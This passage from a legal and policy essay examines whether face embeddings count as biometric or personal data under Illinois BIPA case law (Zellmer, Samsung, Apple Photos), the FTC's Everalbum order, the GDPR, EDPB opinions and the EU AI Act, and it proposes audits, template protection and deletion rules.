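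Goldman (2024), in *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit*, objects that the court overrode the statute's own definition with one from a dictionary. He also notes that the court faulted the trial judge for relying on the concern that Facebook would have to abandon services, but then relied on the same concern itself.

The court's technical reasoning is weaker than its result. The reconstruction experiments turned other embeddings back into faces, and identifying someone doesn't require reconstructing their face. If Zellmer had joined Facebook and switched on face recognition, Facebook could have matched the same kind of numbers to his template and found his name. It could not identify him because it had no template of him and kept no signature. Knowing a person's gender only halves the pool of candidates, but a face comparison at a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000 narrows it as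 much as halving it 13 times.

The court limited its conclusion to the evidence in the case, so a plaintiff with better evidence might win. In a case described in Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*, a California federal judge treated Meta's ability to identify a woman from her voice recordings as an open factual dispute. Stored templates also differ from momentary signatures. In *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), the Ninth Circuit allowed Facebook users to sue as a class over the templates the company made of them.

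In 2024, a Chicago trial judge extended the Zellmer reasoning to embeddings that a device keeps. The case, *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America* (FindLaw), concerned an app on Samsung phones that computes a vector for each face and groups pictures by person. The judge ruled that the vectors were not biometric data because the app only groups unknown faces and leaves the phone's owner to name them. She acknowledged that other courts had ruled the opposite way.

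Her opinion recounts a case in which customers sued the pharmacy chain CVS over face scans taken in its stores. Their first complaint failed because they did not allege that CVS could connect the scans with their identities. They amended it to say that they had typed their names, email addresses and phone numbers into the terminal before the scan, and the case went ahead.

This reading protects people poorly after a leak. A thief could easily identify the person behind an unnamed template by comparing it with named photographs they have, even if the company that held the template could not.

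### Who has the numbers

The Samsung plaintiffs amended their complaint, lost again and appealed. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit ruled against them without deciding whether face templates are biometric. It held that a company possesses or collects data only if it gains some control over the data. Samsung controlled the software, but the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that the company could read, change or use templates stored on their phones.

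The judges compared the app with a camera lucida, a prism that projects a scene onto paper so an artist can trace it. The artist could fill a portfolio with accurate portraits, but the prism's manufacturer would not possess them. The plaintiffs also pointed out that users could back up their photographs to Samsung's servers, but the judges replied that copying photographs doesn't mean copying the templates.

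Apple's position is harder, because some of its users' embeddings reach its servers. Its Photos app turns each face into 128 numbers, called a faceprint, and sorts pictures by person. *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026) reports the ruling Judge Nancy Rosenstengel signed on 30 September 2026. Apple argued that it couldn't be responsible for synced faceprints because they are end-to-end encrypted and it can't read them. The judge held that being able to lock, move or delete the data was enough to count as control.

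The ruling does not find Apple liable. Three questions remain for trial: whether a faceprint counts as a scan of face geometry, whether it can identify someone, and whether Apple controls the faceprints that never leave a device. Apple's chances on the last question look better after the Samsung decision, which rejected the reasoning of an earlier ruling in this lawsuit. Apple won on "face crops", the small pictures cut from around each face, and one group of plaintiffs dropped out as a result. Nobody disputes that Apple published no retention policy for the feature and obtained no written consent in Illinois.

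The judge allowed the case to proceed as a class action in June, describing faceprints as feature vectors that do not associate a name with a face. But Apple knows its users' names and email addresses, and Beecher Local's *Apple can’t shake huge class action over Photos face scans* (2026) quotes her as asking whether Apple could identify people from the faceprints "alone or in combination" with that information. Her question is closer to how identification works than the test in Zellmer. The small size of a faceprint won't help Apple much, because in 2016 researchers rebuilt recognisable faces from FaceNet's embeddings, which also have 128 numbers.

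The possible damages are enormous. 9to5Mac puts them at $32.5 billion, which would correspond to 6.5 million people at $5,000 each.

### An order to delete embeddings and models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices in the US, said that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, told users it would apply face recognition only if they turned it on. For most users, according to the FTC, it was on by default and they couldn't turn it off. The company also trained face recognition models on faces from users' photos, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts.

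The 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete the photographs and videos from closed accounts, the face embeddings of everyone who had not expressly consented to them, and the models it had developed with users' pictures. The order defined a face embedding as data, such as a numeric vector, derived from an image of a person's face, whether or not the data could identify anyone or measured any geometry. A CLIP embedding of a portrait would therefore fit the definition, as would an ArcFace template.

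The order applied to only one company, which agreed to it, so it set no general rule. It still shows that a regulator can write a definition that covers embeddings without settling how they work.

### The EU's definitions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Anyone who processes it needs a legal basis, must inform the person and must answer requests for access or deletion. The rules are stricter for some categories, including health and ethnic origin, which a company can process only under a short list of exceptions such as explicit consent.

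The GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that result from specific technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics and "allow or confirm" that person's unique identification, as quoted by Wenger and colleagues. Such data fall into the stricter category only when they are processed for the purpose of uniquely identifying someone. The same embedding can therefore move from one category to the other when its holder starts using it for a new purpose.

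Under the video surveillance guidelines that the EDPB adopted in 2020, a shop may use software to estimate customers' age and gender for advertising without falling under the strict rules for biometric data, if the software creates no templates to identify people. If the shop wants to recognize returning customers, its purpose is unique identification from the start, even without a name. The EDPB and the Chicago judge in the Samsung case disagree on this point.

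In a 2024 opinion on face recognition at airports, the EDPB found that two ways of storing face templates could in principle comply with the GDPR. Either only the passenger holds the template, for instance on a phone, or the airport stores an encrypted template and only the passenger holds the key. The EDPB found that central storage under the control of the airport, the airline or its cloud provider could not comply, because passengers would lose control of their data and a breach could expose many of them at once.

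In another 2024 opinion, the EDPB considered whether an AI model is itself personal data. A developer can call a model anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting training subjects' data from it, or of obtaining that data through ordinary queries, is insignificant. CLIP and OpenCLIP would struggle to meet that test for well-known people, since they can name faces they learned from captions. DINOv2 is more likely to meet it because it learned no names. Training ArcFace produces a centre for every person in the training set, which is in effect an averaged template, so a developer that kept those centres would hold biometric data even after deleting the photographs.

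### Personal data for one holder but not another

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another. The case, *EDPS v SRB*, did not involve faces. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors, replaced the names with codes and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that coded comments are personal data for a recipient only if the recipient has means it is reasonably likely to use to identify the writers. The comments remained personal data for the Board, which could link the codes to names, and it had to tell the writers where it was sending them.

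Suppose a bank removes the names from its face templates and sends them to a contractor. Unlike a code number, a template still describes a face, so if the templates came from a public version of ArcFace, the contractor could compare them with named photographs from the web. The contractor would have a much stronger claim that it holds no personal data if it received only homomorphically encrypted templates, without the key.

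In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a version of this holder-by-holder test to the GDPR's definition of personal data. It also proposed a new exception for biometric verification when the person alone controls the data or the means of verifying it, much like the airport arrangements the EDPB accepted. In February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers to reject the new definition. The proposal will take effect only if the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

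The AI Act adds rules about uses, including a ban on untargeted scraping of the internet and surveillance footage for face recognition databases. The Commission's guidelines exclude scraping to train a model that generates imaginary people, because such a model can't be used to recognise real people. The GDPR therefore largely governs the collection of web images for models like CLIP. A companion proposal from November 2025 sought to delay the act's rules for high-risk systems but did not change the scraping ban.

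### A shop that never searches for a person

A clothes shop might let customers upload pictures of themselves wearing its products, and compute a CLIP embedding of each picture to find similar outfits. In this example, the shop stores the embeddings on its own server beside the customers' account numbers and never searches for a person.

In Illinois, the shop could not use Samsung's defence, because it clearly controls the data. Its best argument is probably that CLIP represents the whole picture and never locates a face, so there is no scan of face geometry. The argument that the embeddings can't identify anyone would be weaker. Sony and colleagues found that CLIP recognised between 31% and 64% of same-person pairs on tightly cropped faces at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. If the shop has 2,000 customers, a search at that setting would produce only 0.2 false matches on average. An expert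 witness could show a court that the embeddings can identify many of the customers, which is more than Zellmer's lawyers did. The outcome is uncertain, because none of the decisions described here concerns a general-purpose model.

In the EU, the embeddings are personal data because the shop can link them to accounts. The shop needs a legal basis for using them, must tell customers about the index, and must delete a customer's embeddings when it no longer has grounds to keep them. The strict rules for biometric data probably don't apply, since the shop isn't trying to identify anyone.

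The shop's position changes if it uses the embeddings differently:

| What the shop does | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Indexes whole pictures with CLIP to compare outfits | Probably not covered, but untested | Personal data, probably without the strict rules |
| Searches that index for other pictures of one customer | Stronger claim, since the shop is now identifying people | Strict rules apply |
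| Groups unnamed faces with ArcFace on its server | Courts disagree | Strict rules probably apply |
| Matches faces to named accounts with ArcFace | Covered | Strict rules apply |

The first two rows involve the same stored numbers, so an inspector who looked only at the database could not tell them apart. Enforcing a rule based on purpose therefore requires records of the searches staff ran. CLIP also lets staff search by typing a description. If they used that to sort individual customers by race, they might violate another AI Act ban, which covers categorising people from biometric data to infer race, religion and certain other traits.

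### Treating feature vectors as personal information

Wenger and colleagues want regulators to work out what it means for face embeddings to be both personal and biometric data, and they want new privacy laws to mention embeddings explicitly. If the law classified embeddings this way, operators would have to guard against the risks of storing them unprotected. The researchers also had in mind tools that help people avoid face recognition, some of which invite users to share their embeddings with one another.

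For face recognition models, the evidence supports them. A thief with the right model can identify the person behind a template by comparing it with named photographs, even without rebuilding the face.

The main objection to a broad definition is that it could cover almost every image search engine. If every embedding of a picture with a person in it required a written release, a clothes shop with image search would need one from each passer-by in the background. The Ninth Circuit raised a similar concern about Facebook. A law could avoid this problem by adopting the EU's two levels of protection, giving ordinary protection to all embeddings of identifiable people and requiring consent only for those used to recognise them. CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings reveal sex and ethnicity with high accuracy, which is a good reason to give them ordinary protection even where they match faces badly.

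### Auditing general-purpose models before using them on faces

A company that wants to claim its image index can't recognise people should have to test that claim. George and colleagues' audit of CLIP, DINOv2 and similar models offers a template for such a test, but its results differ from those of Sony and colleagues. CLIP's true match rate was 92% in one test and under 20% in another, largely because the tests used different thresholds and some photographs were harder to match. A rule would need to specify both the threshold and the difficulty of the photographs, or a company could choose a test that gave the result it wanted.

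The size of the test also matters. If testers see no false match in *n* independent comparisons, they can be 95% confident that the true FMR is below about 3/*n*. They need about 30,000 comparisons between different people to confirm an FMR of 1 in 10,000 or better, and about three million to confirm 1 in a million, so a sample of 80 people is too small for either.

Audits can't prove that a model is safe, and a company could use a good result as an excuse to ignore later attacks. An audit would be more useful if its result expired, so that the company had to repeat the test when better attacks appeared. The test should cover traits as well as identity. Otherwise DINOv2 would pass, even though a person's sex can be inferred from its embeddings with 98% accuracy.

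### Requiring template protection

IDFace searched a million encrypted templates in 0.126 seconds, so slow search is no longer a convincing reason to store templates unencrypted. A legal requirement to protect templates would therefore be practical for many operators, and the EDPB's airport opinion already comes close to such a requirement.

A law requiring template protection would need careful wording because protection methods differ so much. If it accepted any transformed template, an operator could comply by using BioHashing and storing the keys on the same server as the templates. A thief who took both could then rebuild more than 90% of the faces in an easy dataset. The law should instead specify the attackers a method must resist, including one who has stolen the key, and require tests against current attacks.

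Protection also does not restrain the operator. Clearview could encrypt its whole gallery and still search it for the police. The Apple ruling on encryption matters beyond Illinois because, if encrypting data removed it from the law, a company could escape its duties to the people in its database by securing the data against theft.

### Consent for training data

Prabhu and Birhane object that people never agreed to appear in the large image collections used to train models. American lawsuits have mostly failed to establish a right to refuse. In *Vance v Microsoft* (2022), two Illinois residents sued over Diversity in Faces, a research dataset that included their Flickr photos. Microsoft won because its relevant conduct had taken place mainly outside Illinois, and BIPA does not apply outside the state. Meta is now fighting a suit over the use of Facebook and Instagram pictures to train AI.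 According to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*, Meta argues that the plaintiffs can't show their own photos were used, and that owning a financial services subsidiary exempts it from BIPA. Kimery reports that Amazon and Ring have demanded similar proof over doorbell cameras.

Outsiders can seldom prove that a person's photographs were in the training data, since even the name-guessing attack by Hintersdorf and colleagues misses most people who have only one photograph there. A consent rule would work better if developers had to record where their images came from, so that the burden of proof did not fall on people who can't see the data.

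Requiring consent would respect people's wishes about their pictures, but it would do little to stop face recognition. ArcFace recognises people who were never in its training set, so refusing consent doesn't protect someone from a model trained on other people's faces. The case for consent also depends on how much developers need the faces. Blurring the faces in ImageNet lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point, so for many general-purpose models, removing faces is easier than asking millions of people for permission, but developers of face recognition models need faces to train on.

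### Deleting derived embeddings

A right to have photographs deleted gives people little protection if the company can keep what it computed from them. The Everalbum order also covered the embeddings and the models. Such an order has less effect, however, on a company that has already replaced its model. Everalbum, by then called Paravision, said that it had already released a new model trained without Ever users' pictures, so giving up the old one may have done it little harm.

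A company has to delete the photographs as well as the embeddings, or it can compute the embeddings again, as Facebook could after 2021. Even then, a search engine that copies pictures from the web will probably add the same person again later. To keep that person out, it would have to recognise the face, which requires keeping a template. Someone who wants to be removed must therefore either leave a template on a block list or request deletion repeatedly. A ban on collecting the pictures, as in the AI Act, avoids this choice if it is enforced.

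Deleting a model is a blunter remedy than deleting templates. It makes sense when a company built the model from data it had no right to use, because the company would otherwise keep the benefit. But it does less to protect the people in the training photographs, because a feature extractor contains no list of them once its developers have discarded the centres.

### Whether a stolen face can be replaced

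The lawmakers who passed BIPA wrote that someone whose biometrics are compromised "has no recourse", unlike the owner of a stolen social security number. Bhatta and colleagues call this a misunderstanding. They argue that a leak of photographs is not a pressing problem because most people's faces are already public, and that an operator can fix a leak of templates by switching to a new model. The paper discloses that one of its three authors, Kevin Bowyer, sits on the advisory board of FaceTec, a face recognition company.

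Replacing a stolen face template prevents the thief from using it to log in, provided the thief can't translate it into the new format. Lawmakers who believe that nothing can be done after a breach might not think to require replacement, even though it is cheap.

A thief needs public photographs to put names to stolen templates, yet Bhatta and colleagues find those photographs reassuring. Mai and colleagues rebuilt faces in 2017 when all they could do was submit pictures and read the embeddings, although Bhatta and colleagues maintain that this requires precise knowledge of how the developers trained the model. A new social security number breaks the connection between the old number and its owner's future records, but a new template offers no such protection because the old one still matches any photograph of the same face. A breach notice should therefore tell customers that their accounts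 are secure again, but that whoever holds the old templates may still be able to recognise them.
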